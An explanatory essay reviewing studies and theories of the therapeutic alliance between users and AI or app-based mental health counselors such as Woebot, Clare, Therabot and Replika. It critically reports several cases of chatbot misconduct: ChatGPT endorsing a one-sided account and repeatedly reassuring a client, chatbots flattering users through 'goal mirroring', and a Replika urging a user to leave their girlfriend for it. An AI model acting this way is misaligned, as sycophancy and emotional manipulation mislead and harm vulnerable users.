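Clare is a voice agent that people talk to by phone. It combines language models with rules that psychologists wrote for choosing exercises. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) recruited 527 English-speaking adults through online advertisements. The often-quoted average WAI-SR score of 3.76 (standard deviation 0.72) comes from only 348 of them, who completed the questionnaire three to five days after a first call of about three to six minutes. They could complete it without any other contact with Clare. The lead researcher was affiliated with the company that makes Clare.

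Clare's three subscale scores were close together, at 3.82 for bond, 3.74 for task and 3.73 for goal. Woebot's users, by contrast, had rated the bond far above the task, and their task score was three-quarters of a point lower than Clare's. Better conversation may explain the difference, or the sample may, since Clare's users had volunteered for an eight-week study of the program.

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, had a more thorough test. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. The 106 in the chatbot group got daily prompts to use it for four weeks. They sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health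 treatment*. Their average alliance score was 3.59, and they rated Therabot's similarity to a real therapist 4.90 out of 7.

Alliance scores varied much more among Therabot's users than in the app studies, with a standard deviation of 1.27 against 0.72 to 0.81. Although the average was 3.59, a fair number of Therabot's users probably felt little alliance at all. The app studies may have missed such people, because users who dislike an app tend to stop opening it before researchers survey them. In the Therabot trial, only seven of the 210 participants withdrew.

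Research teams describe similar scores in different words. Schäfer and colleagues call Clare's 3.76 a strong alliance. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of trials, calls Therabot's score moderate. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* says the same result is in line with what patients report for in-person providers.

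### What "comparable to human therapy" rests on

Most of these comparisons use scores other researchers had already published. The control group in the Therabot trial had no therapist, so it had no alliance to rate.

| Counselor | Who rated it | When | Average total | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 60 people | Days 7 and 27 | 4.8 to 4.9 out of 7 | A less sociable version of Laura |
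| Woebot | 36,070 users | Within 5 days | 3.36 out of 5 | Published scores |
| Wysa | 1,205 users, then 226 | Within 5 days, then 3 days later | 3.64, then 3.75 out of 5 | Published scores |
| Clare | 348 users | After 3 to 5 days | 3.76 out of 5 | Published scores |
| Therabot | The group of 106 assigned to it | During a four-week treatment | 3.59 out of 5 | Published scores |
| Limbic's AI agents | Participants in a trial of 227 | One session | No score in Limbic's summary | Six therapists in the same trial |

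The Woebot, Wysa and Clare studies all take their human therapy scores from the same two sources. Outpatients in individual therapy gave an average bond score of 4.0, and people in group CBT for tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, gave 3.8. Beatty and colleagues list the sample sizes as 88 and 26. With 26 people and a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so the true average for such groups could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. Beatty and colleagues also cite a group of 24 depressed patients whose average was 3.6, and a group of 73 whose treatment combined a therapist with online material and whose average was 4.1. A chatbot would probably score within a range this wide unless people disliked it.

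The rule that a bond score of 3.45 or more is "high" also comes from the tinnitus trial. By that rule, a therapist whose clients gave an average score of 3.5 would have a high bond, even though 3.5 is well below the outpatient average of 4.0. Schäfer and colleagues also applied the cutoff to Clare's total, goal and task scores, although it was meant for the bond.

Darcy and colleagues compared Woebot with human therapy only on bond, which was Woebot's best subscale and the one where it is most disputed whether a program can validly be scored. For goal and task, the average client in Maya's table provides a rough standard, with scores of 3.7 and 3.5. Woebot fell about half a point short on both. Wysa was closer, with 3.62 and 3.33, and Clare matched the human therapists on goal and beat them on task. The standard favors human therapists because the average comes from a sample biased toward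 satisfied clients, and no one gave those clients and the chatbots' users the questionnaire under the same conditions.

The version of the questionnaire may also affect which subscale scores highest. Users of Woebot, Wysa and Clare completed the 12-item form, and bond was the highest subscale in all three studies. Laura's users completed the 36-item form, and bond was the lowest. It was also the lowest among 175 users of Solace, a conversational agent for people with chronic pain. In *A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain*, the averages on the 36-item form work out to 5.7 out of 7 for goal, 5.1 for task and 4.9 for bond. Perhaps exercise and pain give people clearer goals than low mood does. But the longer form also has bond statements that are harder to agree with, such as one about the relationship being very important to the client, so a high bond score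 on the 12-item form may only reflect its easier statements.

Woebot and Wysa also departed from ordinary practice by presenting the questionnaire themselves, within the chat. A therapist who read the statements aloud to a client would expect polite answers, and some users may be polite to a program too.

### The Limbic trial

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the only study here that put AI and human therapists in the same trial. Limbic, a company that sells AI tools to mental health services, ran the study. The 227 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, and each had one text-based CBT session. Some talked with a licensed human therapist, some with an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), and some with the same kind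 of model plus the Limbic Layer, which checks the user's messages for emotional and safety concerns and revises the model's draft replies.

Twenty-two clinicians then read the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions, and rated them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Models with the Limbic Layer scored 43 percent higher than models without it, and the company reports that 74.3 percent of the AI sessions outscored the top 10 percent of the human ones. The scale measures competence at CBT, which may help an alliance, but the ratings don't measure the alliance itself, since a client can find a skilled therapist cold.

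Limbic's evidence on the relationship is one sentence in its publicity. Its *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that users gave "therapeutic scores statistically indistinguishable from human therapists" but does not name the questionnaire. *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), from the news site Intelligibberish, describes them as alliance scores, which may be right. Without the items and averages, nobody can compare the result with Clare's 3.76 or Therabot's 3.59.

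"Statistically indistinguishable" is also weaker than "equal". If the participants used the five-point WAI-SR, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the trial had three groups of about 75, it would fail to detect a true quarter-point advantage for the human therapists about half the time. There were also only six therapists, as Intelligibberish notes, so one or two unusually warm or dull people could shift the human average, however many clients each saw. Limbic's own researchers led the study, and the company has an obvious interest in the result.

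The company also calls the trial double-blind, which may mean that participants rated their counselor without knowing whether it was a person or a program. Random assignment and blinding make the comparison fairer, but they also make it less like ordinary use, where people know they have opened an app.

Independent research on competence is less favorable to AI. Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University had 65 students with mild or moderate distress each complete a 30-minute session with a chatbot. Trained raters gave it an average of 38.1 out of 66, against 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies, according to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026). The gap disappeared when the researchers kept only the six best human studies. The chatbot did better than people on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and worse on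 specific CBT techniques. If that pattern is typical, users may feel understood by a chatbot before it has helped them much. Herbener warned that the comparison is indirect, because clients' problems and raters' standards may differ between studies. The same caution applies to the published alliance scores.

### High scores within days

The patients whose bond scores were compared with those of Woebot's users had been in therapy for two to eight weeks. Woebot's users had used it for five days at most, and some of Clare's had spoken to it for only a few minutes. Darcy and colleagues count how quickly the bond formed in Woebot's favor, and they may be right. A person who feels ashamed of a problem may take weeks to trust a therapist with it but have no such trouble with a machine. The most common reason people gave for trying Clare, chosen by 36 percent, was to avoid the embarrassment of talking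 to a human. Jacobson similarly thought that people were comfortable with Therabot because it would not judge them.

Users also distinguish between the statements they rate. Woebot's users gave their lowest rating to the statement about being clearer on how to change, which is reasonable after a few short conversations. Clare's first call covered the user's problems and which to tackle first, so its users had a basis for rating their agreement with it on goals.

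Alternatively, a score taken that early may mostly reflect a first impression, shaped by novelty, relief at finding help and the hopes that led the person to install the app. In that case, it should start high and then barely change with further experience of the counselor. The few repeated ratings fit this pattern. Laura's average total score hardly changed between day 7 and day 27, even though several users told the researchers that Laura had become repetitive. One said that after six or seven days "I could almost predict what she was going to say". Therabot's users had far more contact with it before rating it than Clare's users had with Clare, and they gave a slightly lower score, though they also had more serious problems.

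Averages can also stay flat while the people answering change. Pat, the AI agent for parents, got steady ratings too, but most of the 88 parents in the study by Mostovoy and colleagues gave ratings only once, so the three averages come largely from different people.

Researchers would have to question the same users repeatedly, including those who leave, to tell a lasting alliance from a good first impression. Schäfer and colleagues planned to have users rate Clare again in weeks 4 and 8, but only 53 users reached week 4 and 21 finished the study. By week 4, those 53 were calling Clare less than once every two weeks on average. The users who dropped out had also reported a strong alliance in the first few days.

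## The case for a separate measure of alliance with software

Darcy and colleagues replaced "therapist" with "Woebot" in the WAI-SR but kept its twelve statements, which researchers had written about two people. Some researchers accept that users form a tie with software but think these statements miss much of it. They treat the tie as a separate construct, the digital therapeutic alliance, and have built new questionnaires to measure it.

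The case for a separate measure starts from what people like about a program. They can use it at any hour, without an appointment or a waiting list, and often without giving their name. They don't have to worry about boring it or consider its feelings when they want to stop. The WAI-SR has no statement about availability or anonymity, and a user who trusts a program because it has no opinion of them still has to rate how much it likes and appreciates them. A user who answers literally may give a low bond score to a program they confide in every night.

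The swapped wording may also push scores up. In *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025) consider the example item "The program and I respect each other" awkward. They worry that it leads people to think of the program as a person, or to assume an emotional connection that isn't there. Woebot's users rated their version of the item highly, but the score can't show whether they had no trouble with the wording or the wording gave them the idea.

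### Three questionnaires for apps

| Questionnaire | Starting point | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure | The Agnew Relationship Measure, an alliance questionnaire from human therapy | Bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative; 25 statements in all |
| Digital Working Alliance Inventory | The WAI | Goal, task and bond; two statements each |
| eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory | Bordin's theory, plus three themes that its developers consider specific to digital programs | A conventional subscale (goal, task and bond), sense of relatedness, application-induced accountability, perceived emotional investment |

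The mobile Agnew measure is a questionnaire for apps that people use without a therapist. Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, prefers it to the other adaptations because its developers reworked the original in detail instead of only changing "therapist" to "app". Taylor, D'Alfonso and colleagues (2025) report in *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* that its development also involved interviews with users of an app for psychosis, some of whom missed the app when they had to stop using it.

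The WAI has no subscale for openness or client initiative, and both seem important with software. People may tell a program things that they would keep from a therapist, and only some programs let them choose the subject. But both subscales come from the original Agnew questionnaire, which was designed for human therapy. Their absence from the WAI shows that it is narrow, not that software needs its own scale.

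The Digital Working Alliance Inventory is mostly a shortened WAI about "the app". Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, which takes less than a minute. Taylor and colleagues cite critics who think that neither this questionnaire nor the mobile Agnew measure reflects enough rethinking of the alliance for software. Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026) seem to have seen the same problem, since in *Engagement With Meditation Apps* they added three statements from a therapy questionnaire, including one about being open and honest when using the app.

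Versions of the questionnaire also score answers in opposite directions. In the survey by Adams and colleagues, 7 means "strongly agree". *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 1 means "strongly agree" and lower scores mean a stronger alliance. An average of 6 therefore means a very strong alliance on the first version but a very weak one on the second, so anyone who pools published scores has to check which version each team used.

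The eHealth inventory, which Amit Baumel and colleagues developed at the University of Haifa, departs furthest from the WAI. It adds three parts to a conventional alliance subscale. Sense of relatedness is how connected users feel to a humanlike figure in the program, to the program as a whole or to other people who use it. Application-induced accountability is how responsible the program makes them feel for keeping up the work. Perceived emotional investment is how much their goals matter to them emotionally, including how bad they would feel about failing. The conventional subscale lets researchers compare the new parts with Bordin's three in the same group of users.

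### Why a two-item subscale can score .40

Adams and colleagues gave the Digital Working Alliance Inventory to 536 people who had used meditation apps, most often Headspace or Calm. Cronbach's alpha was .85 for all six statements together, .77 for the goal statements, .68 for the bond statements and only .40 for the task statements.

For a subscale of two statements, the formula for alpha shrinks to

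α = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the two. Working backward, an alpha of .40 means that the two task statements correlated at only about .25, compared with about .51 for bond and .62 for goal. Knowing how someone answered one task statement says little about how they answered the other.

At a correlation of .25, twelve statements would still have an alpha of .80, but with two there is little to offset an odd answer. The two may also cover different sides of the subject. A person can find a breathing exercise helpful but tedious, and would then answer a statement about its usefulness differently from one about its appeal. People who design very short questionnaires sometimes accept low consistency, because two statements that say nearly the same thing would be consistent but would cover less.

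The total score is more reliable. An alpha of .85 for six statements implies an average correlation of about .49 between pairs, well above the .25 between the task statements. The task statements must therefore correlate more strongly with the goal and bond statements than with each other. The six work reasonably well as one general rating of the app, but there is little reason to report a task score separately. The noise in the task score also weakens its correlation with anything else researchers measure. If people's true opinion of the tasks correlated at .30 with their use of the app, the observed correlation would be about .19, even with a perfect record of use.

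### What users say the tie consists of

Because better statistics can't show whether a questionnaire covers the right things, researchers have asked users to describe their relationship with the software in their own words.

Xu and colleagues had 26 university students in New Zealand use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. The students took screenshots of moments that felt emotionally significant and discussed them in weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond, or a "light bond", with at least one of the chatbots. About two-thirds felt some bond with Woebot and fewer than half with Wysa. Ten of the 18 bonded with only one chatbot, so the bond depended on the program as well as on how readily the person bonded with software.

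Much of what the students described would fit under Bordin's headings. They felt closer to a chatbot that seemed to care about them and offered exercises they found useful. One liked that Woebot talked as though the two of them were a team. Others felt connected when a chatbot brought up something they had said before or chatted informally. The students also valued a private place where no one would judge them.

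Control of the conversation was a more distinctive theme. Woebot usually chose the subject and offered ready-made replies, while Wysa waited for the user to type. Some students felt ignored when they couldn't change Woebot's subject, and others had nothing to say to Wysa and wanted to be led. One student wanted both at different times, preferring to start the chat when feeling down but to pick from a list at night, when too tired to type. WAI-SR statements about agreed goals would pick up some of this, but they don't cover who leads.

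The bonds could also break in ways that would be unusual with a human therapist. One student told Wysa about a bad mood, hoping for comfort, and got a list of hotlines. Another remembered partway through that Wysa was "just an app" whose developer needed good ratings in the app store. Because some students kept using a chatbot they felt only slightly attached to, Xu and colleagues regard the light bond as a distinct state, real but easily disrupted. That is plausible, but each student had only two weeks with each program and had agreed to a four-week study that paid them at the end.

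Taylor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had used STOP, an app for paranoia. Its users read short stories about ambiguous situations, fill in missing words and answer questions that steer them toward less threatening interpretations. Although STOP doesn't hold conversations, several interviewees talked about it as friendly or as having a personality, and some wanted a proper ending, such as a goodbye letter. One "felt a bit of a loss" when access ended. Another didn't, explaining that a former therapist could challenge things, whereas the app was an object.

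The researchers sorted the answers into five dimensions. The app's humanness and its personal meaningfulness correspond to Bordin's bond. Progress toward goals corresponds to his goals, and the experience of using the app corresponds to his tasks. Only the fifth, flexibility, has no counterpart. One participant had to fight for face-to-face therapy, whereas using the app was "my choice". Another, who was staying in a crisis house, turned to it when no staff were free. The match with Bordin is partly due to the method, because the interview questions and the first set of codes came from his theory. The finding about flexibility is more persuasive because the theory didn't suggest it.

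These interviews also support the claim that a program's lack of a human response can help. One man had argued with people who questioned his beliefs, but with the app he had time to consider that he might be paranoid. Others were glad that it didn't ask about their childhood. But the app could also feel untrustworthy. One participant suspected that a technical glitch was deliberate.

Some of the 13 had used a control version of the app without the therapeutic content. The interviewer did not know which ones, so nobody can tell whether the people who grew attached to the app had received any treatment from it.

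Ashur and colleagues studied parents who had taken a digital course on handling young children's difficult behavior. They interviewed 16 parents and analyzed written answers from 64. Neither the interviewer nor the parents knew the study was about the alliance, which makes it less likely that anyone talked about a relationship to please the researchers. Of the 64 written answers, 80 percent touched on the tasks, 58 percent on a sense of relatedness, 33 percent on accountability, 11 percent on goals, 6 percent on emotional investment, and none on a bond with the program.

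The zero is weaker support for replacing the bond statements than it looks, because the parents were asked about the program's advantages and what they liked most, and few people would answer those questions by describing an attachment. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, since they sorted the answers under the themes of their own inventory. Even so, emotional investment did poorly, because its definition includes a fear of disappointing oneself or the program, and no parent expressed that fear.

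Sense of relatedness did well, but the parents' comments about it were partly about people. One parent could "relate to the team that created this program", and another felt connected to the facilitator in the videos. Users of the paranoia app also trusted it more because they knew about the researchers and the health service behind it. A parent who feels close to a presenter has a different kind of tie from a student who misses Woebot, though both are ties with "software". A scale that suits a video course may not suit a chatbot, let alone a language model that can talk about anything.

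### A two-factor model for chatbots

After the diary study, the same team used statistics to look for the structure of the relationship. In a study for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, 56 people used two CBT chatbots, Wysa and Youper, over four weeks. The researchers repeatedly refined a set of ratings until they formed coherent groups, then used regression to see which groups were associated with a stronger relationship. *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, an online review of the paper on the CHI 2026 map, reports two main factors, affective support (the emotional side of the help) and goal-oriented assistance (the practical side). Control of the conversation also contributed, as the diary study had suggested.

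The proposed chatbot-specific structure looks like the two-part version of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI). Emotional support resembles bond, and practical assistance resembles goal and task combined. The result may therefore be better evidence that the existing structure applies to chatbots than that they need a new one.

The researchers also concluded that trust and satisfaction result from a supportive, effective interaction and don't produce the relationship on their own. Regression on people's ratings can't establish that direction of cause, because someone who trusts a chatbot from the start may find its replies more supportive. The sample was also small for factor analysis. Both chatbots had free-text input, an informal style and no memory, so comparing them couldn't reveal any effect of memory, which mattered to the students in the diary study.

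### What should count as a digital alliance

Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of the digital therapeutic alliance. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies and proposes a framework that keeps Bordin's goals, tasks and bond and adds user engagement and the factors that help or hinder treatment.

The additions make alliance harder to measure. A person may use an app often because of a good alliance or because the app sends reminders, and researchers want to know which. If frequent use is part of what "alliance" means, a correlation between alliance and use exists partly by definition. A technical fault or a high price can also prevent an alliance from forming without being part of one. The framework is more useful as a list of things to study than as a guide to what a questionnaire should score.

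Other researchers would remove the elements of alliance that don't apply to software. Fangziyun Tong and colleagues argued that users can't have a bond with an app, because a bond is mutual and draws on both parties' experience of life. They prefer the word "connection". They also suggested treating goals as a user's reasons for opening the app, since the user and the app don't negotiate goals. Tong, Lederman and colleagues have since published a questionnaire for fully automated mental health apps in *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)* (2025).

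Taylor and colleagues answer that the bond in human therapy is lopsided too, because therapists use professional techniques and reveal little about their own lives. They add that these bonds vary in intensity, as Bordin had said. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an equal exchange, but it doesn't quite answer Tong, since a reserved therapist still has a life and some view of the client.

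Brünahl makes the most radical proposal. He would drop the word "alliance" for most programs and call the tie a "digital therapeutic nexus", because a nexus can connect things of different kinds. The nexus has three levels. At the informational level, the program gives instructions or facts, such as how to do a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, it expresses sympathy, follows up and makes general suggestions but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it draws on the person's history, challenges them when that is useful and repairs the relationship when a challenge goes badly. He thinks it makes sense to use an alliance questionnaire only at the transformational level.

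Brünahl argues that agreement means little unless disagreement was possible. Therapists of every school question their clients' beliefs, and working through the tension this creates can strengthen an alliance. A chatbot that flatters users and repeats their goals back to them scores highly on agreement without having agreed to anything. Brünahl calls this "goal mirroring", and it would explain why a user might rate a program highly on goals after a few minutes. He places current systems at the first two levels, citing a comparison in which raters found chatbots' replies more empathetic than psychotherapists', while the therapists did more to explore unhelpful patterns and ask clarifying questions.

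The warning about flattery is useful, but the rule that follows from it is too strict. The client who was afraid of flying may never have disagreed with the therapist, yet they had an alliance by Bordin's definition. The rule would also prevent researchers from using an alliance scale to test whether users of merely supportive programs have weaker alliances. Maya's low goal score suggests that the scales have some use at the supportive level.

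The checklist that goes with the nexus may be more useful than the rule. An observer reviews several sessions and notes, for example, whether the program remembers the user's history and whether the user ever challenges it. Reporting these observations next to an alliance score would help readers judge whether the user had agreed with the program or only heard their own views repeated.

### Comparability with human therapy

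The main objection to these new scales is that their scores can't be compared with the decades of scores from older ones. If a team reports that users gave an app 5.2 out of 7 for sense of relatedness, nobody can tell whether those users would have done better with a therapist, which is what a patient or a health service most wants to know. If each research group builds its own scale, researchers soon won't be able to compare one program with another either.

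Supporters can reply that a separate measure would sacrifice little comparability, because the benchmarks for Woebot, Wysa and Clare were thin. If "respects me" means different things for a therapist and an app, equal scores don't show that the relationships are equal. Many practical questions also don't involve human therapists. A developer who wants to know whether users form a better relationship with a new version of a chatbot can ask users of the old and new versions the same questions about the software, as the MIT team did with two versions of Laura.

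Researchers can also use both kinds of questionnaire. The eHealth inventory already includes a conventional subscale, and the WAI-SR adds only twelve statements to any other form. But people may open an app for only five minutes a day, and more of them will leave a longer questionnaire unfinished.

Giving the new questions to clients of human therapists would be just as useful. They could report how freely they speak, who chooses the subject, whether they feel judged and how easily they can get help between sessions. Weekly appointments also make people feel accountable, perhaps more than an app does. If these things matter as much in human therapy, the WAI should have covered them, and a broader questionnaire could serve both kinds of counseling. If clients rate their therapists much lower on these points than users rate programs, the case for treating alliance with software as distinct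 becomes much stronger.

So far the evidence for that contrast comes mostly from users' own comparisons, and many users have little experience of human therapy to compare with. Seven of the 13 people in the paranoia study had seen a human therapist. Tong and colleagues interviewed 19 app users in 2023 and asked them to think of a relationship with a practitioner. Ten had never had in-person therapy, so the researchers asked them to imagine such a relationship, as the National Elf Service's *Is it possible to form a digital therapeutic alliance* recounts.

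## Whether an AI counselor can be genuine

Questionnaires about the relationship between users and AI counselors usually include items on how the counselor feels about the user. Theorists disagree about how users should answer these items. Some argue that a program cannot be genuine with a client, because it has no regard for anyone. Others think that therapy only requires the client to find the counselor genuine, and that some programs already meet this requirement.

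### Why praise from a program may count for less

In *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, Herbener and Damholdt (2025) give the most detailed argument that a program cannot be genuine. They begin with how people interpret one another's behavior. When a friend asks how an interview went, most people take the question as a sign of interest, and they judge how close the friendship is from many such signs. They may misread the friend, but they have no reason to doubt that the friend has feelings.

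A real relationship in Gelso's sense needs the same assumption. A therapist's warmth will seem sincere only if the client believes the therapist is capable of sincere feeling. Someone who talks to an AI counselor usually knows that its kind words come from statistical pattern matching and its developers' choices. Herbener and Damholdt use the term "genuineness gap" for the distance between a program's caring behavior and the user's awareness that it is a machine.

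They explain why the gap would matter using reflected appraisal, the idea from social psychology that people form their view of themselves partly from what they think others think of them. Suppose a man tells his therapist something he is ashamed of, expecting disgust, and the therapist responds warmly. He can conclude that someone who knows the worst about him still likes him, which counts against his belief that nobody could. Therapists call this a corrective emotional experience. If a program replied in the same words, he could not draw the same conclusion, because its friendliness does not reflect anyone's opinion of him. The reply would do less for his view of himself, and the relationship would be less likely to deepen.

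Herbener and Damholdt cite two studies in support of their framework. Seitz found that a chatbot's empathetic messages tended to make people see it as less authentic. Lee and Hahn found that people who did not implicitly attribute consciousness to a chatbot rated its support as less helpful. Neither study tested therapy, and Herbener and Damholdt acknowledge that the evidence is indirect so far.

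Approval can be informative even when it comes from something that has no regard for the person receiving it. A chess program's approval of a move is good evidence that the move is sound, because the program rates bad moves as bad. Similarly, if an AI counselor points out that a client stayed calm in an argument where she had expected to lose her temper, she can check this against her own memory. The counselor's praise is evidence that she did well, provided that it doesn't praise everyone, although it isn't evidence that somebody likes her. Some of the harm that Herbener and Damholdt attribute to the lack of a mind may therefore come from indiscriminate approval, which developers could change. Many clients of human therapists also take comfort in their therapist's attention, even though they know it is part of the job.

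The gap depends on the user's beliefs, so a user who was convinced that the program cared would not feel it. Herbener and Damholdt accept this and expect anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human thoughts and feelings to nonhuman things, to narrow the gap. Loneliness, social anxiety, a humanlike appearance or a chatty style may encourage this tendency. Herbener and Damholdt describe anthropomorphism as a quick, intuitive reaction that can coexist with the slower recognition that the agent is a machine. The same user might feel the gap at one point in a conversation and forget it at another.

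They also describe a credibility gap, which is about whether the counselor seems qualified. A psychologist has a title and a license, and a client may expect less help from a program that has neither, whether or not its warmth seems sincere.

### Being understood by another mind

Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, start from mentalizing, the ability to understand what people do in terms of their thoughts and feelings. On their account, therapy works by building epistemic trust, a willingness to learn from what another person says. Most people are somewhat wary of others' views about their lives, which protects them from bad advice, but people with painful early experiences may be wary of everyone. A client who feels that the therapist has understood their story becomes less guarded. They learn from the therapist, get better at understanding other people, and then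 try out what they have learned with family and friends.

A program can imitate some of this. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite research in which people felt more heard by AI replies than by replies from people without professional training. But they think a therapist's attention means more because it is scarce. A therapist who spends an hour working out what a client means could have spent it on something else, so the effort shows commitment. In one study they cite, people in emotionally difficult situations were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply rather than accept an immediate one from an AI. Gresham College's public lecture *AI as Therapist* (2026) makes a related distinction between responsiveness and empathy.

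Clients practice understanding other people by guessing what their therapist is thinking and finding out when they are wrong. Yirmiya and Fonagy see little value in wondering what a program is thinking, because it does not work like a human mind. They fear that some users will instead accept its statements without question, as they would a calculator's answer.

When a therapist misunderstands a client and then repairs the damage, the client learns that a relationship can survive a misunderstanding. Many theorists regard such repair as one of the main ways therapy changes people. Yirmiya and Fonagy argue that a program's mistake is only a mechanical error, with no second mind that failed to understand. A program that constantly adapts to the user may also leave little to repair.

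They have little direct evidence that people who talk to programs learn less about other people. They call it an open question whether simulated understanding is enough, and they suggest that imagining a mind behind the program might exercise the same ability. They also describe an experiment on mothers and infants that seems to support the idea that inner states matter. Trained observers saw no difference between mothers who had just been through something stressful and those who had not, but the stressed mothers' babies were more upset. This suggests that someone inside a relationship can notice things that observers miss. But the babies must have reacted to something their mothers did, so the experiment can't show that an inner state matters when the behavior is exactly the same.

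### Chatbots as mirrors

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) argue in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* that chatbots help mainly through structured mirroring, in which the user puts a worry into words and the program returns it better organized.

In their example, a user writes that they feel overwhelmed by their mother's decline and don't know how to cope. The chatbot replies that this sounds painful and that watching a parent change can be destabilizing. It picks out two themes, concern for the mother and fear about what her decline means for the user, and asks which is harder. The user may well leave calmer and clearer, but Mahat-Shamir and colleagues believe that the chatbot has added nothing from outside the user's own way of seeing the situation. They use the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's phrase "surplus of seeing" for what another person can notice about you because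 they are not you.

They distinguish between feeling supported, feeling less anxious or depressed for a while, and lasting change in how a person experiences themselves and others. A chatbot might provide the first two without the third. They concede that much human therapy also aims only to relieve symptoms, and leave open whether chatbots can produce lasting change.

In this example, however, the program did more than reflect the user's words back. It inferred that the user was afraid of what the decline meant for them, which the user had never mentioned. If the inference was right, the user learned something.

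In *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the clinical psychologist Daniel Katz describes two clients who used ChatGPT. One, a man in couples therapy, brought a printout in which ChatGPT called his wife's communication "abusive" and suggested that she had traits of narcissistic personality disorder. ChatGPT had only his account of their argument, without the history of trauma and habit of looking out for threats that Katz had learned about over many sessions. The other client kept asking ChatGPT whether he had been right to end a relationship, and the answer was always yes. Katz instead points out that the client is seeking reassurance and helps him tolerate the doubt.

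These are one therapist's cases, and ChatGPT is a general assistant that was not designed as a counselor. Therapists are also more likely to hear about chatbots from clients who still need help. But both clients needed someone who could take a view other than their own, and a program could do that without having feelings. Developers could instruct it to ask for the wife's side of the argument or to decline a fifth request for reassurance. So the mirroring argument is partly a complaint about how current chatbots behave, while Herbener and Damholdt's argument would apply even to a chatbot that behaved perfectly.

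### Why perceived genuineness might be enough

Supporters of the opposite view can point out that nobody can directly observe a human therapist's sincerity either. The link between genuineness and outcome rests on people's ratings, and some of Rogers's successors gave more weight to perceived congruence than to congruence itself. If therapy works through what the client perceives, then whether a program is actually genuine does not affect the result, as long as the client finds it genuine.

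Rogers made congruence, which requires therapists to be aware of their own experience, a separate condition for therapeutic change. A program with no experience to be aware of cannot meet that condition, however genuine it seems to the client.

Gelso also gives weight to perception. Herbener and Damholdt describe his concept of genuineness as the perception that each person acts in line with their authentic self. But his concept of realism requires the client's perception to be accurate, and with a program the two requirements conflict. A user who finds the program genuine because they believe it cares is mistaken about it, and correcting the mistake removes their reason to find its warmth sincere. To meet both requirements, the user would have to find the program genuine for some reason other than believing that it cares about them.

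### What Replika users count as authentic

Some users seem to have found such a reason. In 2022, for the University of Minnesota dissertation *Authenticity In The Age Of AI*, Lopez Torres (2024) interviewed 20 people who had a relationship with Replika, a companion app in which users chat with a character whose looks they choose. In 2023, twelve of them gave a second interview and one more answered by email. Replika is not marketed as a mental health app, but several users with depression or social anxiety thought it had helped them.

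The users all knew that Replika was a program. They found it authentic for different reasons, including that it sometimes felt like talking to a person and that its motives seemed sincere. Some also liked that it was openly a machine. One user imagined their companion eating a virtual banana in a virtual world, and so did not regard its talk of breakfast as fake.

Lopez Torres concludes that users construct authenticity through their own work. One man typed out parts of the dialogue when he watched films with his companion so that it could react. A 90-minute film took him about three hours, until he found scripts online that he could paste in. Others did a kind of repair on their own, overlooking mistakes or rewording messages to avoid setting off a scripted reply. One said that when he told his companion "I understand" after a mistake, he was really reminding himself to accept the system's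 limits.

Several users trusted Replika because it was not human. One said that other people were "not genuine enough", and another thought an AI was more trustworthy because "it can't lie to you". A third guessed that about a quarter of the replies were scripted but did not mind, because the companion was "actually coming through for me". These users take sincerity to mean having no hidden motive, and something without feelings could be sincere in that sense. This answers Herbener and Damholdt better than any claim that the program cares.

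But some of these users' beliefs were wrong. Language models produce false statements, and the company behind a program has motives even if the program has none. One user's Replika urged them to leave their girlfriend for it. Only paying users could make their companion a romantic partner. In early 2023 the developer, Luka, removed erotic roleplay, and almost all the users noticed changes in their companions' personalities. One felt that their companion had been "completely lobotomized". Another said that users were "in their hands", referring to the company. Most users who tried a more capable language model found their companion less authentic because it began to sound like customer service.

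The study shows how users who are attached to their Replika think, but not how common such attachment is. Lopez Torres, who had kept a Replika companion since 2020, recruited on Reddit by asking for people with "a special relationship with their Replika". The study did not measure whether the users' lives improved, and it is easier to serve as a companion for entertainment than as a counselor.

### Authenticity without an inner life

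In *Faking It Right*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Geld (2024) distinguishes ontological authenticity, which would require a machine to have human qualities such as consciousness, from pragmatic authenticity, which requires only that the interaction feel genuine to the user. She prefers the pragmatic kind because nobody understands consciousness well enough to build it and because agents that are almost human can unsettle people. She also has ethical doubts about copying human beings.

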